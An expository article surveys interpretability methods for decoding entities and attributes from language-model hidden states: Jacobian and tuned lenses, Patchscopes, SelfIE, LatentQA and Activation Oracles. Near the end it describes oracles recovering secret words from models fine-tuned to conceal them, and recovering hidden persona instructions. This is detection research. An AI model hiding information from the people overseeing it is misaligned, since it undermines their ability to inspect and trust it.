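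### Averaging over ordinary text

The Jacobian lens applies the same kind of derivative without choosing a relation. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed it at Anthropic and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer they compute

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h^{\text{final}}_{t'}}{\partial h^{\ell}_{t}}\right]$$

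and then apply $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h))$. Here $t$ is the position of the state and $t'$ is that position or any later one. The output is a list of the words that the state would, on average over many contexts, make the model more likely to produce now or further on. The average runs over a thousand passages of 128 tokens, with no labels and no answers to match.

Averaging over contexts makes it harder to read one relation. In the four-word example, suppose that the right map is $\mathrm{diag}(1,-1,1)$ in half of all contexts and the identity in the other half. The average is $\mathrm{diag}(1,0,1)$, which turns Davis's state into $(2, 0, -1)$ and leaves "jazz" and "trumpet" tied at 0.42. With the lens, the user may be able to read the state at an earlier layer, but still has to pick the instrument out of the list.

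Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts in which the model has to compute a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They scored each lens by how highly it ranked that concept at its best layer. The Jacobian lens came first on all six sets, and the logit lens came second overall. The gap between them was small on two-step factual questions and larger on multilingual prompts, arithmetic, poetry and misspellings. The Jacobian lens beat both of the others even when it was averaged over only ten passages.

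The tuned lens did worst. On one prompt, the model has to use Mars as an intermediate step to reach the answer "red". The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network. According to Gurnee and colleagues, it predicts from early signals what kind of word the answer will be, then outputs the most likely word of that kind. If so, an early "red" doesn't show that the model has retrieved the colour of Mars by that depth, because the map may have supplied a common colour.

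In the first third of the network, the matrix part of the tuned lens was almost the identity, and removing the trained vector $b$ made the output nearly the same as the logit lens's. The tuned lens's advantage at these depths therefore came from adding the same vector to every state, much like the crude map that outputs "trumpet" for everybody.

The order reverses on next-token prediction. The tuned lens does best, as expected from its training, and the Jacobian lens does worse than even the uncorrected logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as an advantage because their lens isn't meant to predict the output. That defence is fair given their purpose, but they also designed the tests on which their lens does best. They found that removing or exchanging the directions it identifies changes the model's answers more than doing the same with the other lenses'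 directions. This is stronger evidence about which directions the model uses than about how well the lens reads its hidden states.

The Jacobian lens has no added vector, so it can't give a fixed answer independent of the state, as the crude map does. It isn't trained on attributes either, so it is training-free in the narrow sense that nothing is fitted for the task. But like the relation map, it contains an average of what later layers do. If it outputs "trumpet" at an early layer, the state tends to lead the model towards "trumpet", but the later layers may be part of the reason. The tests above check which unspoken concept is present at a chosen position. They don't measure how many facts the lens can read from the last token of "Miles Davis".

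### Replications on smaller models

An informal attempt to replicate the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 found no benefit over the logit lens. On 60 prompts, the logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 passages instead of 30 changed almost nothing.

The main fault is the choice of measure, next-token prediction. The lens's developers found it weakest at this task, and Belrose and colleagues report that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2. The measure also favors common tokens. When the replication kept only the largest 1% of the matrix's entries, the Jacobian lens appeared to do better at seven layers, but only nine different tokens ranked first across the 60 prompts, and they were generic filler such as commas and spaces. The choice of measure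 can't explain everything, though, because the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting words up to five positions ahead, which is closer to its purpose. The replication never tested unspoken intermediates, so the central claim about the lens remains untested on GPT-2.

Fitting details also matter. In the GPT-2 attempt, leaving out the first 32 positions of each passage improved the lens's typical rank at early layers by a factor of about 20, though the lens still performed worse in the comparison. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, the documentation for a set of lenses fitted to an open model, describes other pitfalls. Anthropic's code measures how a state affects the output of the second-to-last layer, not the last, and it excludes the final position, whose sum has a single, nearly identity-like term. Recording a block's input instead of its output gives the neighbouring layer's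 matrix, which is so similar to the correct one (a cosine similarity of 0.96) that the mistake looks like noise.

Results on newer models are more favourable. *JLence*, an independent reimplementation on GitHub, used a prompt asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In Qwen2.5-7B, the Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" between 11th and 61st at layers 8 to 10, while the logit lens ranked it below 50,000th in the middle of the network and didn't find it until about layer 22. In Gemma-2-9b, "Paris" reached the top at layer 25 with the Jacobian lens, six layers earlier than with the logit lens, and "France" was close behind.

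This is clear evidence that the correction can make earlier layers readable. It is weaker evidence that the lens shows the steps of a deduction, because "Paris" is strongly associated with the Eiffel Tower whether or not anyone asks about a capital. An example in *J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, avoids this problem. Its prompt stops after saying that the animal that spins webs "has", so "spider" is neither in the prompt nor a natural next word. In a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model with 34 layers, the Jacobian lens ranked "spider" first at layers 22 to 24, while with the logit lens the word appeared only after layer 26. This result comes from a single prompt.

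*JLence* also found that the Jacobian lens sometimes predicts the next token better than the logit lens, contrary to what one would expect from the Claude results. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens matched or beat the Jacobian lens in the middle layers. But on the 7-billion-parameter version, the Jacobian lens's top token at layer 19 agreed with the model's final choice 11% of the time, compared with 3% for the logit lens. The Jacobian lens had a similar advantage in the middle layers of Gemma-2-9b. Its poor results on GPT-2 may therefore partly reflect that model's size. However, size is only one possible explanation, because the comparison covers few models and they also differ in training and fitting corpora.

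### Reading names longer than one token

All of these maps end in the unembedding matrix, so they return single tokens. When the intermediate concept was photosynthesis, the Jacobian lens could offer only "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried to get round this with what they call a template lens. They had Claude write short passages leading up to each of about 12,700 words without using the word, and averaged the hidden states at the ends of the passages. For word $w$, with average state $\mu_w$, the template is

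$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the states over all passages, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. The score for a word is the dot product of its template with the state. On 126 two-step questions, the template lens did about equally well whatever the length of the intermediate word, while the Jacobian lens got much worse as words grew longer.

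The template lens replaces the unembedding matrix instead of correcting its input, and it loses much of the Jacobian lens's advantage. Each template is in effect a linear classifier for contexts where the model is about to say a word $w$, and it takes a few hundred passages to build. Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes returns the answer prematurely in early layers. It can also return only words that have a template.

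The Entity Lens needs no list. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025) presents it as an extension of the logit lens, although it works quite differently. The Entity Lens feeds the state at the last token of a name back into the same model in place of a token embedding, together with a trained vector that prompts the model to write out the name. The model then generates as many tokens as the name requires. Each layer has its own trained vector, which is the same length as a hidden state, and the model stays frozen.

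The researchers trained and tested these vectors on names in news text. The best models, among them Phi-2 and Pythia-6.9B, reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly from the state alone. When the researchers trained new vectors to recover random three-token sequences, Phi-2 reproduced only 9% of them. The states evidently hold information about names that they don't hold about arbitrary strings. How often a name occurs in a large training corpus mattered more for recovering it than how many tokens it has.

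The lens identifies an entity, which can be useful when the text only describes it. In "The City of Lights iconic landmark", it produced "Paris" for "The City of Lights" and "Eiffel Tower" at "landmark". Its output doesn't include when the tower was built or who designed it.

The Entity Lens requires training. The single vector it trains is too small to store thousands of names, but the model that does the decoding is large enough. Phi-2 recovered 33% of the names from the embedding of the last token alone, before any layer had combined it with the rest of the name. Only about 13% of the names are single tokens, at least by Pythia's tokeniser, so many of the other matches must be names that Phi-2 completed from their last piece, as a reader might get from "brot" to "Mandelbrot". The 65% therefore partly measures how well Phi-2 can guess names.

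Morand and colleagues combined the Entity Lens with a map for a relation. Unlike the averaged Jacobians, this was an ordinary linear map, trained on 50 pairs to turn a landmark's state into its country's state. The lens then generated the country's name from that state. The combination got 74% of the test countries exactly right. Averaging the states of all the tokens in a name, instead of using the last token alone, made the name easier to recover but made attributes such as the country harder to recover.

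## How does patching an entity's state into another prompt retrieve its attributes?

Patching doesn't need a separately fitted map for each relation, because the researcher writes the relation into an inspection prompt and the model's later layers produce the answer from the patched state. For example, a researcher can patch the same state for Miles Davis into a prompt about instruments, one about birthplaces, or one that calls for a general description.

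### Two runs and one vector

Ghandeharioun and colleagues call any arrangement of this kind a Patchscope. To read Davis's instrument, one would proceed as follows:

1. Run the inspected model on a source prompt that contains the name, and save the state $h_i^{\ell}$ at the name's last token after layer $\ell$.
2. If necessary, apply a mapping $f$ that turns the state into a vector the decoding model can use.
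3. Run the decoding model on an inspection prompt, such as "The instrument played by x", up to layer $\ell^*$.
4. Overwrite the state at the placeholder x with the saved one.
5. Run the remaining layers and let the model generate text.

In symbols, step 4 is

$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell})$$

where the bar marks a state in the second run. Five settings define the readout: the inspection prompt $T$, the position $i^*$ of the placeholder, the mapping $f$, the decoding model $\mathcal{M}^*$ and the layer $\ell^*$. The source prompt can affect the output only through the one vector.

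The logit lens is the special case in which the decoding model is the inspected model, $f$ leaves the state unchanged, and $\ell^*$ is the last layer. No attention comes after that layer, so the wording of the inspection prompt can't affect the output at the patched position. Only the final normalisation and the multiplication by $W_U$ remain. If $f$ is a trained affine map instead, the result is the tuned lens.

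In the four-word example, patching Davis's state into the last layer gives "jazz" for any prompt. Patching it in one layer earlier, at the end of "The instrument played by x", lets attention add a contribution from the word "instrument", as it did from "plays the", and "trumpet" then ranks first. An earlier target layer leaves the model more layers in which to use the relation, but those layers can also add facts that were not in the state.

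### How much depends on the prompt

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested whether a single GPT-J state holds information about more than the next token by moving it into an unrelated prompt. They took the state at the last word of "Madison Square Garden is located in" and put it at the end of a generic prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", at the same layer. If the state holds enough information, GPT-J continues with "New York City".

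The test used 1,000 positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and it mainly measured whether the patched run also predicted the token after that. With a fixed prompt, accuracy at layer 14 was about 20%, the same as for a bigram model, which guesses each token from the one before it. Replacing the words of the prompt with ten trained vectors adds a training step, but it raised accuracy to about 48%. With the fixed prompts, GPT-J had evidently not extracted all the information it could from the same states.

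Accuracy was no higher for tokens inside names (44%) than for tokens in general. Pal and colleagues also applied the trained version to every state in "Marty McFly from". The states at "Marty" gave the surname "McDonough" at some layers, since GPT-J hadn't yet reached "McFly". The output at "from" involved a film starting at about layer 6, and by layer 25 it was "Back to the Future".

### Three inspection prompts

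| Readout | Inspection prompt | Mapping | Decoding model | Target layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | irrelevant | none | same | last |
| Future Lens | generic words or trained vectors | none | same | same as source |
| Token identity | repeated tokens, then x | none | same | same as source |
| Relation cloze | "The largest city in x" | none | same | all tried |
| Entity description | three described entities, then x | none, or affine | same or larger | same as source |

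Ghandeharioun and colleagues designed the last three. The token-identity prompt lists random tokens, each followed by an arrow and the same token, and ends with the placeholder. It is meant to recover the model's next-token prediction from an intermediate state. From layer 10 upwards, it did so more accurately than the logit lens and a tuned lens in all four models tested, which included GPT-J and LLaMA 2 13B. In the first ten layers, it was no better than the logit lens.

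Part of this advantage is expected, because the patched state still passes through all the remaining layers, which both lenses skip. The tuned lens in this comparison was also fitted by linear regression from intermediate states to final ones. Belrose and colleagues' version, which was trained to match the model's output probabilities, might have done better.

A relation cloze is a phrase that states a relation and leaves out the subject, such as "The largest city in x". To test whether GPT-J's state for "United States" yields "New York City", the researchers took the state at "States" from a passage of Wikipedia text and patched it over x in this cloze. They repeated this for every combination of source and target layer. It worked most often when both layers were early or middle ones. Late source layers did worse, probably because the state there has shifted towards predicting the next token,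 which is also why relation maps fail at those layers.

This prompt did at least as well as a trained probe on 11 of the 12 relations in the main comparison, but the scoring was generous. For each source layer, an answer counted as correct if it appeared in the first 20 generated tokens for at least one target layer. GPT-J has 28 layers, so each state had up to 28 chances. The test also included only facts that GPT-J could complete when prompted normally. In addition, the state may carry over an answer from the source passage, for example if the passage mentions New York before "United States".

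### From Wales to Diana

The entity-description prompt gives short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and then ends with x, so the model continues by describing whatever the patched state represents. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used it to follow how a model puts a name together over its early layers. They gave Vicuna 13B the source prompt "Diana, Princess of Wales" and patched the state at the last token into the same layer of the inspection prompt. The descriptions, slightly shortened, were:

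| Layer | Description |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | Country in Europe |
| 4 | Title held by female sovereigns or by queens consort |
| 5 | Title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales |
| 6 | Diana, Princess of Wales (1961–1997), first wife of Prince Charles |

The state first represents only "Wales", then a princess of Wales, and finally Diana. This progression fits how attention works, since attention can bring information from earlier tokens into the last one gradually. The logit lens can't show this progression because its output at such early layers is mostly uninterpretable.

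The earliest descriptions also show how much the decoding model fills in. At layer 1, the state for "Dwayne Johnson" produced the company Johnson & Johnson, and the state for "Queen Victoria" produced Victoria's Secret. These states hold little more than a surname or first name, which Vicuna completed with something familiar. The completion varies by model. "Will Smith" began as the Smithsonian in Vicuna 13B and as the gunmaker Smith & Wesson in Pythia 12B. Similarly, the state at layer 6 might only identify Diana, with Vicuna supplying her dates and husband.

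For a broader test, the researchers took the 200 most popular and 200 least popular subjects in PopQA and patched states from Vicuna's first ten layers. They compared each output with the subject's short Wikipedia description using RougeL, which scores overlap by the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Scores rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell. They were much lower for the least popular subjects, as expected if Vicuna had learned little about them. The measure is crude, since the output "American actor" gets a perfect score for any actor whose Wikipedia description is "American actor".

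Reading from the last token also assumes that its state represents the whole name, but it doesn't always. Morand and colleagues found that Phi-2 could reproduce 64% of names exactly from that state alone, and 93% when it also had the original text to copy from.

### What the placeholder leaves behind

Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that the placeholder causes the fall after layer 5, so the entity may not be fading from the state. If the patch goes in at layer 8, the layers below still hold the states that the model computed for the letter x. Every token that the model generates afterwards also passes through those lower layers, where it attends to x instead of the entity.

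For "Paris Hilton", Vicuna described a type of pasta at layer 1 (presumably because the last token, "ton", suggested "rigatoni"), then the hotel chain, and at layers 5 and 6 the socialite. At layer 7 it produced "Placeholder for a variable or concept", and at layer 10 "x is a placeholder". For "James Bond" at layer 10, it described a variable for the number of a film in the Bond series, which probably came from x and Bond together. The evidence is only a handful of examples, and some names were unaffected. Vicuna continued to describe "Queen Victoria" as the queen through layer 10.

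When the placeholder is the last token of the prompt, the model computes the first generated token from the patched position itself, so the original placeholder doesn't affect that token. In a prompt such as "The capital of X is", however, the word "is" can attend to the original X in the lower layers, so the original X may affect even a one-word answer.

The source and target layers also rose together in this experiment, so we can't tell from the scores which one caused the fall. Morand and colleagues used the Entity Lens, which inserts the state below the first layer and so leaves no trace of a placeholder, and they recovered names best from the middle layers. They used different models and a trained vector, but their result suggests that the entity is still readable well after the early layers and that the decline in Vicuna comes at least partly from the patching.

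### A larger model as the decoder

The decoding model can be a larger member of the same family. The hidden states of Vicuna 7B and 13B differ in length, so the mapping $f$ has to convert between them. Ghandeharioun and colleagues fitted affine maps between the layers of the two models, much as one fits a tuned lens. With the token-identity prompt, the larger model then recovered the smaller model's next-token prediction up to about 70% of the time for Vicuna and 80% for Pythia. Patching into an early layer of the larger model worked best.

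Vicuna 13B also produced better descriptions from the 7B model's states than the 7B model did, for both popular and rare entities. There was no such gain for Pythia, whose 12B model described its own states worse than the 6.9B model described its own. The larger Vicuna model may know more about the entities, so its better descriptions don't establish that the smaller model's states held more than that model could express.

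### Two-step questions

Patching can also test whether a model can use an entity that the text describes but doesn't name. To complete "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic", a model must recall that the company is Microsoft and who runs Microsoft. It may be able to recall each fact separately but fail to combine them. Ghandeharioun and colleagues chained facts from the relation dataset into 1,104 questions of this type and kept only the 46 for which Vicuna 13B could recall both facts separately. Of these, 33 are about the country a food comes from (its capital, currency, language or largest city), so the test is small and narrow.

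The researchers processed "the company that created Visual Basic" separately, took the hidden state at its last token, and patched it over the last token of "The current CEO of". Vicuna answered 50% of such questions correctly with this patching, compared with 19.57% when it continued the full question and 35.71% when the prompt began with "Let's think step by step."

The comparison favours patching in several ways. A patched question counted as correct if any of the 1,600 combinations of source and target layer (40 × 40) produced the answer, while each ordinary prompt had one attempt. The researchers also chose the positions using their knowledge of where each part of the question began and ended. The step-by-step prompt had only 20 tokens for both the reasoning and the answer. The percentages also may not all refer to the same set of questions, because 35.71% isn't a possible share of 46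 (it equals 15 out of 42).

Ghandeharioun and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept, not as a rival to step-by-step prompting. That seems right, because the experiment is better evidence about the hidden state than about reasoning. For half of the questions, a state taken from a description of an entity could replace the entity's name for at least one pair of layers.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two prompts that differ only in the system instruction, which asks for either step-by-step reasoning or just the answer. States from the reasoning run replace the state at the last prompt token in the direct run. The choice of layers is more limited because each state is patched into the same layer it came from, and only three late layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B are used. The rest of the direct run is unchanged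 and the model always picks its top token, so any change in the answer comes from the patch. A patched state can recover the right answer even when the reasoning it came from ends in a wrong one. But a state from such a late layer may already contain the final answer, so this design is less suited to finding intermediate entities.

### Where the intermediate entity appears

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman et al., 2024) used the entity-description prompt to find where in the network each step of a two-step query takes place. Its example is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The intermediate answer, called the bridge entity, is John Lennon, and the final answer is Yoko Ono. The relation comes before the name here, unlike in "Miles Davis plays the", so the state at "Imagine" can draw on the word "performer" and may come to represent Lennon.

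They built 82,020 such questions and tested six models from the LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3 and Pythia families. To exclude guesses, they dropped any question a model could answer without the song ("The spouse of the performer is") or without the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"). They then compared questions a model answered correctly with questions it got wrong despite knowing both facts.

Patching recovered the bridge entity (Lennon, in the example) from the state at "Imagine", or at the equivalent position in other questions, in 41–78% of cases, depending on the model and the group of questions. It recovered the final answer from the state at the question's last token in 71–86% of the cases the model got right. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at about layer 8 and the final answer at about layer 17. Biran and colleagues conclude that the model finds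 Lennon in the early layers and his wife in later ones.

As in the earlier experiments, one good result among many was enough for success. The researchers patched each source layer into every target layer and sampled three outputs each time. Another problem, specific to this prompt, is that a description of the song "Imagine" would naturally mention Lennon. The test therefore works only if it distinguishes a text about Lennon from a text about the song that mentions him.

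The paper attributes the failures to timing, as its title suggests. If a model finds the bridge entity too late, the remaining layers may no longer contain the fact needed for the second step. The measured timings offer modest support for this. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared three layers later on failed questions than on questions the model answered correctly. The delay was smaller in three other models, and in the remaining two the entity appeared slightly earlier on failed questions.

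A more direct test was back-patching, in which the researchers took a state from a later layer and put it into an earlier layer at the same position in the same prompt, so that the model could process it through its early layers again. For 32–66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and position, patching between at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. When the researchers back-patched the last token in LLaMA 2 13B, the successes came mostly from moving upper-layer states into low layers, which fits their explanation. At the end of the inner phrase, the useful states came from low layers instead, and the extra processing probably helped with the first step.

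Biran and colleagues acknowledge that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions, because only some pairs of source and target layers work and nobody knows in advance which. The share of wrong answers it corrects is also hard to interpret without a baseline. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 such pairs, and some might produce the right answer just by disrupting the computation behind the wrong one. Repeating the experiment with states from unrelated prompts would show how often that happens.

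### Do the steps happen in order?

A model can answer a two-step question without using the bridge entity if its training texts often mention the first and last entities together. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, write that Biran and colleagues overlooked these shortcuts. That seems a little harsh, because Biran and colleagues removed questions that a model can answer from prompts like "The spouse of Imagine is", which should exclude some of the shortcuts. But a model may fail on that odd wording and still rely on the association when it answers the full question.

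Yang and colleagues instead searched about 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose first and last entities never appeared in the same document. They tested 41 models on the resulting 7,232 questions. The best models combined known facts more than 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 6% of the time when it was a year, as in a question about who won a prize in the year someone was born. The figure for countries is based on at most 166 questions. Models also formed a representation of the bridge entity more often on the types of question they answered well. This fits the sequential account, but it is only a correlation.

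*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) provides further support, using models trained on invented chains of people, such as the instructor of someone's teacher. Probes found all the bridge entities at the last token of the question, with earlier steps in shallower layers and later steps in deeper ones. Training on such data gives a model less chance to learn shortcuts than training on web text, so the model may be more likely to work step by step.

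In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the patching method of Biran and colleagues to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, using real-world questions of two to four steps. The bridge entity still became readable first on two-step questions, but the order changed on longer ones. On four-step questions in Llama 3, the final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity became readable at the subject, at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues suggest that the accumulated words of the question make some answers likely before the model has worked through the steps.

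Layer 4 is very early for the answer to a four-step question. Patching from such early layers produces noisy text that can name the right entity by accident, and a single accidental match at layer 1 lowers the average layer of first appearance. Liu and colleagues filtered the outputs to reduce this noise, and the reversal in Llama 3 remained. In GPT-J, however, the first bridge entity appeared before the final answer on four-step questions, at layer 5.4 compared with 9.5 in the unfiltered results, although the model answered only 42 of those questions correctly.

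They also measured how much the early states matter by replacing them with states from a run in which noise had corrupted the subject. In GPT-J, replacing early states at the last few tokens of the question lowered the correct answer's probability more than replacing those at the subject. In Llama 3, replacing early states at the last tokens had much less effect than replacing those at the subject. Llama 3 therefore seems to make little use of the early answer that patching finds at the last tokens.

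## How can a model be made to describe an entity from its activations?

A prompt like "The instrument played by x" retrieves an attribute only if the attribute naturally continues the prompt, so the researcher has to find wording that works. Chat models have learned to carry out requests, so the researcher can instead put hidden states (which most of these papers call activations) in place of a message's words and ask the model to summarise the message or answer a question about it. SelfIE does this with an unmodified chat model, while later methods train the decoding model to read hidden states.

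### SelfIE and its relevancy score

*SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) uses a chat model's ability to summarise a passage in its prompt. In the inspection prompt, five placeholder tokens take the place of the passage, and the model's reply already begins "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". To read Llama-2-70B-Chat's state for Miles Davis, one would replace the hidden states of all five placeholders at layer 3 with that state, whichever layer it came from, and let the model finish the reply. Inserting the state before layer 20 generally worked better than inserting it later, possibly because a late insertion leaves too few layers for the information to reach the end of the prompt.

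The model often carries on writing after it has described the state. If it produces "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the state may hold only "Mount Everest", and the rest may follow from those two words. Chen and colleagues therefore give each generated token $t_i$ a relevancy score:

$$r_i = P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i})$$

Here $I$ is the inspection prompt, $t_{<i}$ is the text generated so far and $h$ is the inserted state. The second term uses the same prompt with the placeholders unchanged.

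Suppose the model writes "Miles Davis, jazz trumpeter", and "trumpeter" has a probability of 0.60 with the state and 0.55 without it. The score is only 0.05 because the preceding words already made "trumpeter" likely, so the state may still encode the instrument. If the reply had opened with "trumpeter", the probabilities might be 0.30 and almost zero, for a score of about 0.30. That would show that the word depends on the state, although, as with patching, the later layers may have supplied the instrument.

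Chen and colleagues tested SelfIE on passages from text-based games that describe actions and the condition of objects. Given the hidden state at an object's last mention, the model had to choose which of two conditions the object was in at the end of the passage. They report that SelfIE recovered 60–80% of this information, about as much as a linear probe trained on 100 examples. Guessing would be right half the time, so the lower end of that range isn't impressive. The answers also came from the passages, so the test doesn't cover facts stored in the model's weights.

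The results depend on how well the model follows instructions. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 failed to choose either option in 27% of its replies, and the 70-billion-parameter version in 4%. When Chen and colleagues excluded these replies, the small model was about as accurate as the large one. A description may therefore be poor because the decoding model had trouble following the request, rather than because the hidden state lacks information.

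One of Chen and colleagues' examples concerns a fictitious person named McQueen. Successive descriptions linked the name to McDonald's and Scotland, then to a doctor called McLean, and finally to a researcher in psychiatry. They interpret this sequence as a trace of how Llama came to invent an answer about McQueen. They may be right, but Llama also wrote the descriptions, and if it makes up a career for McQueen when asked about him, it might also make one up when describing its hidden state for his name.

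### Training on questions about hidden states

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) proposed training the decoding model to answer open-ended questions about hidden states, a task they also call LatentQA. Their training method is Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). In the paper's 2026 version, they argue that SelfIE and Patchscopes are brittle because these methods insert states from later layers where a model normally receives token embeddings, and the two look quite different. Training can teach the decoding model to handle the difference.

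The training data need questions with known answers, so Pan and colleagues built the data from instructions. In one example, the instruction is to imagine being a pirate, the user asks what colour the sky is, and the assistant replies in pirate style. The decoding model is asked how the assistant will speak, and the correct answer is "Like a pirate". OpenAI's o1-preview wrote most of this material. The dataset has 16,732 examples: 4,670 about goals, 3,359 about personas and 8,703 about information given in the prompt.

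For each example, LIT takes the states of the chosen tokens at layer 15 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and inserts them at layer 0 of a copy of the model, followed by the question $q$. It then adjusts the copy's parameters $\theta$ to make the right answer $a$ more probable:

$$\max_\theta\; \log P_\theta\big(a \mid h_1^{15}, \dots, h_n^{15},\, q\big)$$

If these states always included those of the instruction's tokens, the decoding model could learn to read the word "pirate" from that word's state. Pan and colleagues therefore supplied only the states of the user's question in some examples. These can still carry traces of the instruction, because attention can copy information into them from the earlier tokens.

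For example, LIT might be given the hidden states of "the World Cup winner Italy" and asked for the country's currency, to which the right answer is "Euro". On relations of this kind, LIT was on average 38.2 percentage points more accurate than earlier methods for decoding hidden states, despite having no task-specific training. But because its trained decoding model receives a state for every token, it may recognise "Italy" more reliably and then recall the currency itself. Answering from recovered text in this way is called text inversion. The gain therefore doesn't show that the states contained more than the earlier methods could find.

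In a second test, the model had a hidden instruction to pretend to be a particular person, and the decoding model received only the states of the user's messages, which did not contain the person's name. In the harder version, all 25 people were scientists and the question was about the assistant's most famous discovery. LIT's accuracy in identifying the scientist was 77.3 percentage points higher than SelfIE's and 18.7 points higher than GPT-4's, although GPT-4 also received the assistant's replies. The states of ordinary user messages evidently carried information about the hidden identity.

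According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, one weakness of the approach is that it is unclear how well the learned mapping generalises. The obvious remedy is to train on more varied tasks.

### Activation Oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoding models, or "oracles", on a much wider mixture of tasks. An oracle's prompt contains the number of the layer the states came from, a question mark as a placeholder for each state, and a question in ordinary language, in that order. For the Miles Davis state, the question might be "What instrument does this person play?", and the oracle would reply with a word or a sentence.

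The states enter after the oracle's second layer. If $h$ is the oracle's own state at a placeholder and $v$ is the state under inspection, the new state is

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is a vector's length. The formula keeps the direction of $v$ but rescales it to the length of $h$. If $h = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and $v = (0, 20)$, then $h' = (3, 4) + 5 \times (0, 1) = (3, 9)$. Using $v = (0, 0.2)$ would give the same result. One oracle can thus accept states from layers where vectors differ greatly in size, but it can't use any information carried by the length.

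Karvonen and colleagues first tried overwriting the placeholders, as LIT does. During training, the oracle's own vectors at those positions, measured just before they were overwritten, grew to 20 times their normal length with insertion after the first layer and 100,000 times with insertion after the second. This is possibly because overwriting discards these vectors, so training does little to keep them small. Switching to norm-matched addition fixed the problem. Addition isn't essential, though, since the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 used overwriting at the first layer.

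The original placeholder therefore remains part of the sum. In same-model patching, a leftover placeholder like this could lead Vicuna to describe the letter x instead of the entity. But an oracle is trained on a million examples, from which it could learn to ignore the placeholder.

| Training task | Examples | States supplied | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from the LatentQA data | 64,000 | all tokens of a passage, or one to three | free-text answer |
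| Yes/no questions from seven datasets | 336,000 | usually one, near the end of the text | yes or no |
| Predicting nearby text | 600,000 | one, or a run of up to 50 | the tokens before or after |

The states come in equal shares from points 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the inspected model. The text-prediction task needs no labels, so researchers can produce as many examples as they like. It also trains the oracle directly in text inversion, because in half of these examples the oracle must predict the tokens that came before the supplied states. For the state at "Davis", one of those tokens would be "Miles".

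The yes/no questions include statements from the relation dataset of Hernandez and colleagues, each correctly labeled as true or false. An oracle trained on these questions has therefore been trained on some of the dataset's facts. If the same facts are used to test what it can report about entities, its score would partly measure what it learned in training.

Karvonen and colleagues mainly tested the oracles on models fine-tuned to hide something. In one test, they used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B-IT, each trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. The prompts didn't contain the word and the oracle hadn't been trained on these models, so it must have got the word from the hidden states. It did less well at stating facts that a model had learned about invented people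 through fine-tuning.

Varied training seems to help. The full training mixture gave the best result in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. When Karvonen and colleagues held the number of examples at 400,000, a mixture that included text prediction still beat one without it on most measures.

Oracles performed much worse on states from the first tenth of the network. They had no training on these layers, which may also contain less of the relevant information. This limits their use for studying how a model combines the parts of a name. Vicuna 13B, for example, resolved "Diana, Princess of Wales" in the first six of its 40 layers, mostly in the range where oracles perform poorly.

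### Changes to the recipe

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to reduce made-up details in the oracles' answers, as well as answers too vague to be proved wrong. They measured progress on AObench, their own set of tests, where guessing scores zero and the original recipe scored 0.244.

Replacing the LatentQA questions helped most. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote each new question by splitting a passage of the inspected model's written reasoning in two and asking about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part, but possibly answerable from the first part's hidden states. This change alone raised the score to 0.310, compared with 0.274 from using text generated by the inspected model instead of web pages for the prediction task. Reading from layer 22 of Qwen3-8B instead of layer 18 added 0.025,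 and reading five neighbouring layers at once added about 0.05. Doubling the strength of the inserted state made little difference overall but raised the score for avoiding invented details from 79% to 85%.

With all four changes, the AObench score was 0.435. The score for vagueness, also adjusted for guessing, rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low. Bauer and colleagues say the changes improved capability marginally and ease of use substantially, and they warn that the language models grading the answers are noisy. The new questions are about how a model reasons, so it isn't clear that the improved oracle would be better at reading a musician's instrument from his name.

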